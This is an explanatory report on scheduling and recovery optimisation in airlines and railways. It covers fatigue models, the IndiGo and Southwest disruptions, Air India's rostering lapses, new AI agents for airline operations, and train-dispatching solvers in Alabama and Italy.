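*Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue research, describes a test of a fatigue model called SAFE on 324 airline pilots. Its predictions correlated strongly with how tired pilots said they were (0.85) and less strongly with their reaction times (0.57). It overestimated fatigue in the morning and underestimated it in the evening, and underestimating is the more dangerous error. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* cites a study of 1,400 rail accidents in which another model's scores were associated with the risk of accidents attributed to human factors. But a score can't show whether a particular pilot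 is fit to fly. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables*, another review, concludes that these models can't predict an individual's fatigue, because they are based on group data and people differ in their need for sleep, their body clocks and their response to tiredness.

### Using the prediction in a solver

A planner can use predicted alertness as a limit or as a penalty. With a limit, the solver rejects any plan in which a flight's predicted alertness, A, falls below a chosen minimum, M. With a penalty, it adds

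w × (M − A)

to the plan's cost for each flight below the minimum. A planner who sets the weight w too low will get the tiring flight anyway, while a limit may leave flights without a crew.

Hellerström and colleagues used a limit, and their results are the main evidence for the industry's argument that optimisers can protect crews without raising costs. When they replaced the duty rules with a minimum predicted alertness, the schedules protected better against fatigue than those built under any of the three sets of rules, and used crews more efficiently overall. They then used the model to improve the Chinese rules, trying nine changes and keeping five, including a ban on calling a pilot to work twice in one day and a shorter maximum for duties that ran late into the night. Average flying time per working day rose by 6%, from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours 21 minutes, and predicted alertness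 in the most tiring parts of the schedule rose by 250 to 700 points on a 10,000-point scale.

One of the five changes relaxed the minimum rest after duty, so the gain in these figures came from placing rest and work at better hours, not simply from adding rest at equal cost. The researchers also used the same Boeing model to build the schedules and to judge them, and a solver will exploit a model's errors as readily as gaps in a duty rule. They warned that nobody had fully validated the model in airline operations. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that efficient rosters have to be tiring. Jeppesen (2011), which had a product to sell, went further and called strict limits inadequate for controlling fatigue after testing seven sets of duty rules on 300 fleets.

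### IndiGo, December 2025

IndiGo carries about two-thirds of India's domestic passengers and was operating more than 2,300 flights a day in late 2025. India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced new duty rules in January 2024. Rediff's *DGCA Revises Flight Duty Norms* reported that the rules raised minimum weekly rest to 48 hours and moved the end of the official night from 05:00 to 06:00. The previous minimum for weekly rest was 36 hours, according to the broadcaster DW. Aviation & Defence Universe, a trade publication, lists the new limits for duties that run into the night as eight hours' flying, ten hours' duty, and two landings instead of six.

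The rules eventually took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. Aviation minister Naidu told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that IndiGo had promised to comply fully and had confirmed it was ready for its winter schedule. IndiGo's chief operating officer had estimated that the changes would require about 3% more crew. Instead, its pilot numbers fell by 7% between March and December, from 5,463 to 5,085, according to government data in Hindustan Times' *INDIGO SCALED UP OPS BUT PILOT COUNT DIPPED DATA*.

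Between 3 and 5 December 2025, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. On the worst day it operated only 706 flights. Gajara (2026) reports in *IndiGo Cancelled 5,689 Flights In December 2025, Affecting Over 9 Lakh Passengers* that cancellations for the month reached 5,689 and affected about 902,000 people. IndiGo's chief executive, Pieter Elbers, objected that the airline had made the later cancellations in advance and warned its passengers.

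On 3 December IndiGo blamed minor technology glitches, the change to the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new duty rules, according to *Clarification on news item appearing in moneycontrol.com dated December 04, 2025* (2025), a stock-exchange filing by its parent company, InterGlobe Aviation. The airline said the combined effect was impossible to anticipate. It told the regulator that it could not yet identify an exact cause and that it had been seeking exemptions or more time, Business Today (2025) reported. Its chairman told passengers that IndiGo had complied with the new rules, and denied that it had engineered the crisis, according to Onmanorama (2025).

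Sharma (2026), in *IndiGo flight disruptions*, lists the main causes identified by the DGCA's four-member inquiry committee: "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules, deficient software support, and management failures. The committee rejected the explanation that outside events alone were to blame. The trade outlet FlightGlobal quotes its finding that rosters "were designed to maximise duty periods" and left minimal margins for recovery. The airline had come to rely more on moving crews as passengers and on swapping aircraft between flights. Both practices save resources when flights run on time, but they also make one crew's flight depend on another crew's punctuality.

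The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.45 million), made up of a one-off 18 million for several breaches and 3 million a day for 68 days of non-compliance with the new duty rules. IndiGo also had to pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, to be released in stages as it improved its staffing, fatigue management, digital systems and oversight. The regulator cautioned the chief executive, warned the chief operating officer, and ordered the airline to relieve the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre of his duties. It also cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec*. The fine was much smaller than the refunds to passengers, which had already passed 7.5 billion rupees by the time Naidu spoke.

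The daily fines ran until 10 February 2026, when a temporary exemption from some of the rules also ended. The DGCA had granted the exemption during the crisis so that IndiGo could restore service. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports that the Airline Pilots' Association of India objected, saying that the DGCA had agreed in November to grant no exemptions for commercial reasons. The ministry also ordered an internal inquiry into the DGCA's own conduct. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* reports that nearly half of the DGCA's approved posts were vacant in August 2025.

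### Air India, June 2025

Six months before IndiGo's collapse, the DGCA ordered Air India to remove three officials from crew scheduling. According to news agencies that saw the order of 20 June 2025, Air India had scheduled crews who did not meet requirements on licences, rest or recent flying experience, and those crews had flown. NDTV's *Aviation Body Orders Removal Of 3 Air India Officials Over Crew Rostering* quotes the order as describing "repeated and serious violations" that the airline had itself disclosed. The DGCA also warned that further violations could lead to suspension of the airline's licence, as The Week's *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* (2025) reported.

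Reuters, in a report carried by StratNews Global, also linked the removals to flights from Bengaluru to London on 16 and 17 May that exceeded the pilots' ten-hour flying limit. Reuters said the action was unrelated to the crash of an Air India aircraft in Ahmedabad on 12 June.

The violations came to light in a review after Air India moved from a crew-management system called ARMS to one supplied by the company CAE. The order dates only their discovery to after the change, so they may have started under the old system. The failures it named were in scheduling, compliance monitoring and accountability. On this evidence, the change of software may have helped to expose the problem.

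### Software or management

The case against IndiGo's software is harder to judge. The government repeated the finding of deficient software support in a written reply to parliament in January 2026, according to DT Next's *Domestic airlines cancelled 6,890 flights affecting over 9.66 lakh passengers in Dec*. But Patel notes in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* that the committee's full report is confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rostering program contained the wrong rules, whether staff lost track of crews (as happened at Southwest Airlines in 2022), or whether the program was too slow at building new rosters.

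The evidence against the airline's managers is more specific. They had almost two years' notice of the rules. The order that set up the inquiry criticised IndiGo for failing to forecast crew availability, train people in time and realign its rosters, according to The Week's *IndiGo flight disruptions Panel submits probe report to DGCA* (2025). Planners could have used a working solver to make the forecast months ahead, by running the winter schedule under the new limits and counting the flights left without a crew. They could then have repeated the run with fewer flights or more pilots. Managers would still have had to decide which flights to cut or whom to hire.

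Other Indian airlines adapted to the same rules without a similar collapse, and SpiceJet added 100 flights to carry stranded passengers. This is strong evidence that the rules alone did not cause IndiGo's collapse. IndiGo's software may still have contributed, because the other airlines may have had better systems as well as larger reserves.

It is also unclear whether IndiGo simply had too few pilots. Tripathi reports in the Hindustan Times that, according to an internal government document, the airline had 4,575 pilots for its 307 Airbus aircraft in November, 891 more than required by an international benchmark of 12 per aircraft. The figures suggest that IndiGo used its pilots badly, but the benchmark ignores how many hours each aircraft flies and how many of those hours are at night. An airline that flies a lot at night would need more pilots under the new rules than the benchmark implies.

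A solver can produce what the committee called over-optimisation even when it works exactly as its designers intended. If it plans a night duty with a ten-hour limit at 9 hours 45 minutes, a 20-minute delay can make the last flight illegal for that crew, and the airline needs another crew. A duty planned at nine hours would stay within the limit despite the delay. The extra 45 minutes is a buffer, but a solver that minimises only cost treats it as waste, like a standby crew that never flies. Someone has to require buffers as a constraint or give them a value in the objective. IndiGo's managers were responsible for doing so, and the committee found that they had concentrated on getting the most out of crews and aircraft.

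Poor software may have made that choice harder to see. A solver can cut a few minutes of spare time from each of thousands of duties, and a planner who looks only at the total cost will see a steady improvement. Most plausibly, managers left the airline with too little slack and weak software then slowed the recovery, although only the confidential report could confirm the software's effect.

Since the crisis, Elbers has left IndiGo and the airline has appointed Willie Walsh, the former head of IATA, as chief executive, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). The government had ordered IndiGo to add reserve crews, and the airline planned to hire more than 1,000 pilots. But Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that it added 18,000 flights and only 330 pilots in the financial year to March 2026. In July 2026, IndiGo offered India's competition authority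 a commitment to convene a crisis group within 15 minutes of any disruption affecting more than 30% of a day's planned capacity. Its managing director, Rahul Bhatia, has asked for a review of the duty rules, arguing that they raise costs and make Indian airlines less competitive. Pilots' groups oppose any relaxation, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*.

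## Reassigning aircraft and crews after a disruption

When a flight can't leave as planned, controllers usually look for an aircraft first, then a crew, and finally seats for the passengers. They start with the aircraft because spare aircraft are scarcer than spare crews, and an airline can fly a crew as passengers to wherever an aircraft is waiting. Passengers come last because the airline can't rebook them until it knows which flights will operate.

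Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* describes how an airline replaces an aircraft that is running late. Controllers find another aircraft, and crew control checks whether a qualified crew can legally work the changed flight. A dispatcher assesses the flight for the new aircraft and current conditions, and ground staff need to know which aircraft to prepare. The controllers have to reconsider the aircraft if no crew can take the flight, and everyone has to check again if conditions change during the checks.

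### A free swap that costs two flights

Suppose aircraft 1 is due to leave Dallas for Chicago at 14:00 and stay there overnight. It is coming in late with crew A on board and can't leave before 15:30. Aircraft 2, of the same type, is already in Dallas with crew B, which is due to fly it to Denver at 16:00 and back by 21:00, Dallas time. The controllers can swap the aircraft, so that aircraft 2 goes to Chicago at 14:00 and aircraft 1 goes to Denver at 16:00. Both flights then leave on time, with no apparent drawback.

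But crew A is still in the air at 14:00, so crew B has to fly to Chicago and crew A has to take the Denver trip. Crew A reported for duty at 06:30 and has already flown two flights. Flying to Denver and back would make four, and the American table of duty limits allows 12 hours for four flights, so the crew must finish by 18:30. It can reach Denver at 18:00 but can't fly back before the limit. Crew B spends the night in Chicago, although its next flight leaves from Dallas in the morning.

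| Flight | Wait for aircraft 1 | Swap the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Chicago, 14:00 | 90 minutes late | On time |
| Dallas–Denver, 16:00 | On time | On time |
| Denver–Dallas, 19:00 | On time | No legal crew |
| Crew B's flight from Dallas next morning | On time | No crew |

A standby crew in Dallas would make the swap work by flying aircraft 2 to Chicago. Crew B could then wait for aircraft 1 and fly to Denver and back as planned, while crew A could travel to Chicago as passengers and start the next day's work from there. Using the standby crew is probably worthwhile if 90 passengers would otherwise miss the last connection of the evening in Chicago. If all the passengers live in Chicago, a 90-minute wait costs the airline less and keeps the standby crew available for a worse disruption. A controller who deals with aircraft, crews and passengers in that order learns whether the swap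 is worthwhile only after choosing the aircraft.

### Solving all three together

A solver can avoid the bad swap by choosing aircraft and crews at the same time. The simplest version of the problem resembles the one for crew pairings:

minimise Σᵣ cᵣxᵣ + Σₖ dₖyₖ + Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

subject to, for every flight i,

Σᵣ aᵢᵣxᵣ + zᵢ = 1

Σₖ bᵢₖyₖ + zᵢ = 1

Here xᵣ is 1 if an aircraft flies route r for the rest of the day, yₖ is 1 if a crew works sequence k, and zᵢ is 1 if the airline cancels flight i. aᵢᵣ is 1 if route r includes flight i, bᵢₖ is 1 if sequence k includes it, and c, d and p are costs. Further constraints give each aircraft one route and each crew one sequence. The first equation requires each flight to have an aircraft or be cancelled, and the second requires each flight to have a crew or be cancelled. The controllers who made the swap in the Dallas example had solved only the first equation.

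Passengers make the problem harder because the cost of cancelling a flight, pᵢ, isn't fixed. Cancelling a flight to Chicago costs little if the next one has plenty of empty seats, but much more if the airline cancels that one too. Crews also change aircraft during the day, so one late arrival can hold up the aircraft its crew is due to fly next. The solver also has to account for delays, which it can do by treating each possible departure time as a separate copy of the flight. If each of 20 flights can leave on time, leave after one of three delays, or not leave at all, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, before the solver has assigned any aircraft or crews.

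A controller needs an answer while the affected flights are still on the ground. If a solver takes 20 minutes and the controller spends another ten checking the result, the plan can't change any flight that leaves in that half hour. At an airline with 4,000 departures a day, that is more than 80 flights on average. Developers therefore usually limit the search to flights near the disruption, require the schedule to return to normal by a set time, and accept a good answer instead of waiting for the best one.

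The solver needs the position of every aircraft and crew, the hours each crew has worked, the maintenance due, the standby crews available and the passengers' bookings. It returns a list of flights to delay or cancel and new assignments for aircraft and crews. Some relevant conditions are rarely in the data. In the cold of December 2022, for example, Southwest had trouble with the hydraulics of its jet bridges and the fuel in its ground vehicles. A controller can phone an airport and learn that it is handling half its usual number of departures, but the solver will keep planning for the usual number until someone changes the figure.

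### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest used separate programs to reassign aircraft and crews after a disruption, and over Christmas 2022 it could no longer match crews to aircraft. In February 2023, the airline's chief operating officer (Watterson, 2023) and the president of its pilots' union (Murray, 2023) gave the US Senate's commerce committee detailed accounts, both titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*.

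Southwest's dispatchers handled delays and cancellations with Baker, a program the airline had built to reroute aircraft and passengers. According to Murray, it took little account of crews. Crew schedulers used a separate GE Aerospace tool that employees called SkySolver. The usual order of recovery was therefore built into two programs, and people had to reconcile the programs' outputs.

Winter Storm Elliott hit Denver on 21 December. Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, as it normally did before a large storm, but the weather was worse than forecast. The airline then cancelled nearly all its Denver flights from that evening until the morning of 23 December, and nearly all its Chicago Midway flights from midday on 22 December until the end of 23 December. These were its two largest stations, and a quarter of its flight crews started and finished their work there.

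Most crews worked three-day pairings. If a pairing contains four flights a day and the crew can't leave home on the first morning, up to 12 flights may need another crew until the original one catches up. Schedulers covered some of these flights with reserves from other bases. But the storm moved east, communication between the operations control centre and the crew schedulers deteriorated, and more cancellations came shortly before departure. Schedulers who had just built a plan for the next day had to start again.

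According to Watterson, a weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December. Southwest's software kept running, unlike in the complete outages at Comair and Delta, but its schedulers could not record changes fast enough to keep crew records current. Watterson testified that without current records, the software could not find crews for uncovered flights.

An outdated record is worse than a missing one, because a solver will use it. A record may show a crew landing in Denver at 18:00 when their flight has been cancelled and they are still in Dallas. The solver may then assign them to a departure from Denver. Somebody has to find the crew, usually by telephone, and meanwhile further cancellations make other records wrong. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later said the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

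Southwest's schedulers began matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Pilots and flight attendants spent hours on hold. The airline had to find them hotel rooms before they could rest and fly again, but many couldn't get one. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* quotes a message that dispatchers sent to a cockpit computer: "Sched is asking to confirm who is operating this flight." In another message, a dispatcher told pilots that the schedulers were so far behind that dispatchers weren't allowed to walk over and talk to them.

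Southwest had plenty of pilots during the collapse. By the union's figures, between 1,000 and 2,500 travelled as passengers each day, and one spent five days at work without being assigned a single flight. The airline also flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, many on routes it had cancelled for passengers. Murray said that Southwest couldn't assign some pilots to fly the planes they were already travelling on as passengers. The crew on board could see that solution, but the airline had no quick way to put it into the schedule. The union also estimated that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours, so the collapse probably made crews more tired as well.

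On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December. It ran about 1,500 a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, and used the time to move crews and aircraft back into position. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. Murray criticised how the airline chose which flights to cut. He said it cancelled those it considered uncrewed, but very few lacked an assigned captain and first officer, and the cuts broke still more connections between crews and aircraft.

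The union counted 16,700 cancellations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900 and more than two million stranded passengers. The department's legal order, *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), uses the larger figure for flights that Southwest had "cancelled or significantly delayed", which may explain the difference. Southwest put its losses at more than $1.1 billion, Fortune (2023) reported.

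### The airline's explanation and the union's

Southwest blamed its winter preparations. Watterson told the senators that the airline lacked the equipment to keep Denver and Midway working in such cold, and that the resulting cancellations overwhelmed its crew-scheduling staff and software. He said the software couldn't repair a large backlog of broken pairings. Southwest Airlines (2023) used its own review and one by the consultancy Oliver Wyman to identify three root causes: insufficient winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor communication between departments.

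Executives had blamed the software more during the crisis. Beene (2022), in *Southwest Air's execs overwhelmed by winter storm*, quotes Jordan telling employees on Christmas Day that the airline was suffering from "a lack of tools", and Watterson describing its systems as "overmatched". In February, Jordan told an interviewer that the storm had overwhelmed the technology, but that the technology had not caused the collapse.

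Murray agreed that Southwest had prepared badly for the storm, but he traced the collapse to years of underinvestment in crew scheduling and to managers who ignored warnings. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida had led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost the airline $75 million. The union blamed crew-scheduling processes then too. Murray had said on a podcast in November 2022 that Southwest was one thunderstorm or one router failure away from "a complete meltdown". Watterson confirmed at the hearing that the union had given warnings and said the airline had acted on some of them, according to KERA News' *'You were warned': Senators target Southwest Airlines December travel breakdown in hearing* (2023).

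The two sides therefore describe much the same sequence of events and disagree mainly about where it began. The 2021 episode supports the union's account, because it suggests that Southwest could lose control of its crews without record cold or frozen equipment. The airline can reply that Elliott closed two of Southwest's largest crew bases at once, which a better solver could not have prevented. But it might have shortened the recovery. American, Delta and United had largely returned to normal while Southwest was still cancelling more than half its flights.

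Murray also testified that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, and he blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and its patchwork of systems. This is good evidence that the tool did not fail everywhere, but it doesn't show that the tool was adequate for Southwest's situation, because the other airlines may never have built up such a backlog of broken pairings. The supplier later developed a function for that kind of backlog and offered it to Southwest and other customers, which suggests that the original product had a gap that only Southwest had exposed. An airline that tests recovery software on ordinary bad days could easily miss such a gap.

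The Transportation Department fined Southwest $140 million over its overwhelmed call centre, late flight notifications and late refunds, but made no finding about the crew software. It also closed an investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, without making a finding. Southwest denied breaking the law but accepted the order as a settlement.

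### Repairs, and whether anything has tested them

According to the hearing transcript in Cantwell's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Watterson said the software fix would go live the next day. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee chair, asked whether the outcome would be different if the same event happened a week later. Watterson replied only that the technology would not stop working, and repeated that winter operations were the root cause and would take longer to fix.

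By July 2023, Southwest had installed the new function and trained extra employees to join the crew schedulers at short notice. It had set thresholds on a monitoring dashboard for when staff should escalate a problem, because nobody had recognised early enough that bad weather had turned into a crew crisis. It had also put network planning and daily network operations under one senior manager. It planned to align the aircraft and crew recovery tools more closely, which addressed the union's complaint about Baker and SkySolver. It also bought de-icing trucks and 200 engine covers for the airports.

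In January 2023, an FAA computer failure stopped departures across the country. Watterson said the outage gave Southwest a chance to test some of its first changes, and that the airline ranked third of ten for punctuality that month despite several snowstorms in Denver. But the software fix could not have been tested in January because it went live only in February.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) reports that Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including on optimisers for recovering aircraft and crews. Among the ten largest American carriers, Southwest rose from sixth in 2022 to third in the first nine months of 2025 for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of scheduled flights it operated. The department attributed the improvement to the investment and excused the airline from paying the last $11 million of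 its fine.

These rankings don't isolate the effect of the new software. Southwest also spent money on gates, flight planning and other systems at the same time, and its rank depends partly on how its rivals perform. The December collapse also lowered the 2022 results. More importantly, a nine-month average mostly reflects ordinary days, so it can't show how the tools would handle another week in which two large bases closed and thousands of pairings broke.

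### Who approves a recovery plan in 2026

GE Aerospace now sells a solver for recovering a whole airline network. CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist* reports that company data scientist Evan Edwards told an industry conference in July 2026 that three major US airlines use it to recover from large disruptions. According to Edwards, it takes in crew, flight and hotel data and helps airlines change schedules, move aircraft and staff, and assist passengers. Including hotel data makes sense because Southwest crews without rooms could not rest. The number of users is a supplier's claim. In the reported remarks, Edwards did not name the airlines, say whether a controller must approve each plan, or give any figures for delays or cancellations avoided.

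The arrangement is clearer for the Crew Tracking Optimizer, a decision-support product that Jeppesen ForeFlight launched in December 2026. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds Optimized Crew Tracking Solution* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the product generates several recovery plans for the whole network, and that controllers compare them and choose one. The software also checks whether each crew can legally fly, which flights still lack crews and how many reserves would remain. Lufthansa Cargo uses the product, and Swiss International Air Lines plans to.

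One claimed benefit of using software to reassign aircraft and crews is that airlines need fewer standby crews, but IndiGo's collapse showed the danger of leaving too little margin for recovery.

In October 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight also announced its first AI agents for airlines, programs that can carry out tasks in several steps and draw on different sources of data. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) describes three, all of which run on a platform called Airflow. Trip Trading helps crew members exchange trips, and Target Mastery helps planners build crew schedules. Augmented Ops Control compares possible responses when an aircraft or crew becomes unavailable, taking account of cost, fatigue, reserves and crew connections.

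Each airline seems to choose how much human approval Airflow requires. When Jeppesen ForeFlight introduced the platform in July, it promised customers "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as their operations required. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, also reports that customers can adjust the level of human oversight. An airline could presumably require less approval for small changes, such as a trade between two crew members, while keeping it for cancellations. However, the company also says that Airflow provides recommendations and the reasoning behind them, and that people remain responsible for acting on them, which would mean that a person must approve every change.

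If an agent needs approval for every change, its proposals can pile up when controllers are busy during a storm, just as the crew changes did at Southwest. If it can act alone, it can keep up, but it may make a series of changes based on a crew record that is already wrong. Jeppesen ForeFlight was still looking for airlines to join a development phase in October, and it expected a wider release in early 2027. No airline has yet published results on how the agents perform in a real disruption.

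Suppliers are also trying to connect the programs that airlines use for different parts of a recovery. In October 2026 SITA agreed to buy Flightscape, CAE's airline operations software business, for $500 million. CAE supplied the crew system that Air India adopted before disclosing its rostering violations. More than 90 airlines use Flightscape's software every day for tasks including crew management, flight planning and operations control. The sale should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Common ownership could make it easier for these programs to share data, but departments will still need to work from the same version of the plan and learn promptly when it changes.

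## Deciding which train goes first

Railways also have to repair their plans during the day, and much of that work is reordering trains. If two trains need the same junction and one is running late, the dispatcher must decide whether the punctual train should wait. On a single-track line, trains in opposite directions can pass only at stations. Suppose train A is due to wait at station 1 until train B arrives from station 2. If B is late, the dispatcher can keep A waiting, or send A on to station 2 and hold B there. If B is very late, the dispatcher can hold it at a station further back.

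In *Integer Programming Techniques for Train Dispatching in Mass Transit and Main Line*, Lamorgese, Mannino and Piacentini point out that dispatchers have a few seconds to decide which train goes first, and the decision may affect the network for hours. Dispatchers rely on experience, rules of thumb and a rough sense of each train's importance. On many modern lines, automatic route setting already handles trains that run on time, but choosing a new order when trains are late is harder to automate.

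### What the interlocking prevents

A signalled line consists of block sections, each of which may hold only one train. The interlocking rejects a conflicting route whether a dispatcher or a program requests it, and automatic train protection brakes a train that passes a red signal. Corman, D'Ariano and colleagues explain in *Effectiveness of dynamic reordering and rerouting of trains* that when two trains need the same free section, only one gets permission to enter, and the signals make the other slow down or stop.

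With this protection, a poor choice of order only causes delays. A program with bad data could send slow freight trains ahead of expresses all day without putting two trains in one section. This makes the choice of order easier to delegate than many other operating decisions, because a railway can try an imperfect program on real trains and risk only delays. Crew rostering has no such barrier, since no device in the cockpit stops a crew from flying an exhausting duty that a solver has planned.

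Dark territory has no such protection, so software that issued the written permissions there would be making a safety decision.

A safe order of trains can also bring the line to a halt. Suppose two eastbound trains occupy both tracks of a station on a single-track line, and a westbound train is already on the section to the east. The westbound train can't enter the full station, and the eastbound trains can't leave until it does. Railway engineers call this a deadlock. The interlocking has kept the trains apart, but somebody now has to back one of them up. The dispatching software on several Italian regional lines checks whether a dispatcher's own decisions would lead to a deadlock.

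### One junction, two trains

Suppose a freight train reaches a junction at minute 0 and a passenger train at minute 1, and each occupies it for 5 minutes. Let t_F and t_P be the times at which the freight and passenger trains enter. Neither can enter before it arrives, so t_F ≥ 0 and t_P ≥ 1. The junction holds one train at a time, so one of these must also be true:

t_P ≥ t_F + 5 (freight first)

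t_F ≥ t_P + 5 (passenger first)

Solvers normally work with constraints that all apply at once, and these two can't both be true. Programmers therefore add a yes-or-no variable, x, which is 1 if the freight train goes first and 0 if the passenger train does. They also add a large number, here 60, that switches off whichever constraint doesn't apply:

t_P ≥ t_F + 5 − 60(1 − x)

t_F ≥ t_P + 5 − 60x

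When x is 1, the first line makes the passenger train wait until the freight train has cleared the junction. The second line becomes t_F ≥ t_P − 55, which has no effect here. When x is 0, the second line makes the freight train wait for the passenger train to clear the junction, and the first line has no effect.

| Order | Freight train's delay | Passenger train's delay | Total delay | Cost if passenger minutes count three times |
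|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight first | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 |
| Passenger first | 6 minutes | 0 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 |

A solver that minimises total delay sends the freight train first. If each minute of passenger delay counts three times as much as a minute of freight delay, it sends the passenger train first. The answer changes at a weight of 1.5, where both orders total 6 weighted minutes. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides which train goes first, as with the penalties in crew planning.

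Liebhold (2024), in *Evaluation of Dispatching Algorithms in a Railway Lab Under Realistic Conditions*, gives the delay weights for a German program called OptDis. She calculated them from each train's mass and a factor for its class, then divided the result by ten for freight trains. Compared with a minute's delay to a local passenger train, a minute counted 12.5 times as much for a high-speed train, 3.3 times as much for a regional express and 2.1 times as much for a long-distance freight train.

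At the junction in the example, these weights would make the freight train wait for a high-speed train but go ahead of a local train. With a regional express, the two options would be nearly equal, with a cost of 13.0 if the freight train went first and 12.7 if it waited. Local passengers might object to waiting for freight, but the formula is based on tonnes rather than passenger numbers.

### Thirty conflicts, a billion combinations

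Each conflict adds a yes-or-no variable, so n conflicts give up to 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten conflicts and more than a billion for 30. Some combinations are impossible. For example, three trains at one junction form three pairs and so eight combinations, but two of these are circular (A before B, B before C, and C before A, or the reverse), which leaves six possible orders. A dispatcher on a busy line still can't compare all the possibilities, and Corman and colleagues note that experienced dispatchers usually look for simple solutions, which are often not the best.

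A solver avoids checking every combination by proving that whole groups of them can't beat the best plan it has found. In crew planning, the prices of the flights give it a useful lower limit on cost. The train model gives a much weaker limit, because the solver calculates it by temporarily allowing x to be a fraction. If x is ½, the two constraints become t_P ≥ t_F − 25 and t_F ≥ t_P − 25, and both trains can cross the junction on time. The lower limit is then zero, although the best real plan has an objective value of 6, so the solver can rule out very little until it has settled x.

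Dividing time into short periods, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each, gives better limits, but Lamorgese and colleagues found that it created too many variables for practical use.

Even a few trains can be hard to schedule if they have many possible routes. *Solving train scheduling problems* (Mannino, 2025) describes a case with six trains, an average of 213 routes for each, and 23,000 yes-or-no variables. A dispatching program in service has about 22 seconds to find a plan, but after ten minutes a leading commercial solver on its standard settings still had a gap of 100% between its best plan and its lower limit.

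Practical systems make the problem smaller. Lamorgese and colleagues' program divides the work much as dispatchers do. It first decides where trains should meet along the line, treating each station as a single point. It then checks whether each station's tracks can handle the planned arrivals. If they can't, it adds a constraint that rules out that plan and tries again. It also ignores a potential conflict between two trains until a trial plan contains it. In a test on the lines around Foligno in central Italy, an average early-morning problem contained 13,777 potential conflicts. The program had to settle only 154 of them and took about four seconds.

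### Alabama, 1980

In September 1980, Southern Railway began using a minicomputer to help dispatch trains on the northern part of its Alabama Division. The computer revised its plan automatically as conditions changed, and dispatchers used the plan as advice. Sauder and Westerman (1983), in *Computer Aided Train Dispatching*, report that train delay was more than 15% lower after the system was introduced. The paper gives the saving as $316,000 a year and projects another $3 million a year from extending the system to Southern's other divisions.

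Sauder and Westerman worked for the railway and its parent company. Their figure also compares the periods before and after the change, so lighter traffic or better track could explain some of the gain. Still, the result shows how early a railway found a solver's advice good enough for daily use on a complicated line.

### Milan, 2007

Milan's metro let software carry out its own decisions. In 2001 the city's transport company, ATM, set out to automate traffic control at the metro's terminal stations, where trains arrive, change direction and leave again. *Real-Time Traffic Control in Railway Systems* (Mannino, 2011) describes the system. Remote equipment reported the positions of trains and the state of switches and signals. The solver chose a route through the station for each train and a time for each movement, and the system then signalled the next movements to the trains. The cycle had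 to finish within five seconds, which left the solver less than one second. At Sesto, the main terminal, trains ran 90 seconds apart at peak times, so losing even a few seconds caused a delay that the station could not make up.

The contract required the system to do better than dispatchers before ATM would accept it. Software and people can't control the same trains at the same time, so ATM's engineers chose eight pairs of one-hour periods with equivalent traffic. In each pair, the software controlled a terminal for one hour and the dispatchers controlled it for the other. The test measured how far trains deviated from the timetable and how evenly they were spaced. Lamorgese and colleagues report that the software improved both by an average of 8%.

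Eight pairs is a small sample, and delays differ from hour to hour. The people who reported the result had also helped build the system. But the customer chose the hours, and the comparison used real trains carrying passengers, which is very rare in this field.

ATM started using the system in July 2007. In *Optimal Real-Time Traffic Control in Metro Stations*, Mannino and Mascis call it the first successful use of optimisation for controlling metro stations in real time. Dispatchers could still reroute a train, change the timetable or close a track, and the solver planned around their decision. Lamorgese and colleagues write that the system ran until 2009, although Liebhold still listed it as in use in 2024.

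### Advice on regional lines

On main lines, the same researchers' software mostly advised dispatchers. From 2011, their program ranked several solutions for dispatchers on the single-track line between Trento and Bassano del Grappa in northern Italy, and it later spread to other Italian lines. The dispatchers often chose the top-ranked solution.

Italian operating rules barred the program from proposing some solutions. Lamorgese and colleagues estimated the effect of these rules from a week of traffic in January 2013. Without the rules, the share of trains finishing no more than five minutes late would rise from 90% to 95%, and the share finishing more than 15 minutes late would fall from 7% to 1%. These delays were computed, not observed, but they suggest that a railway can install a good solver and lose much of the benefit by keeping rules written for manual dispatching.

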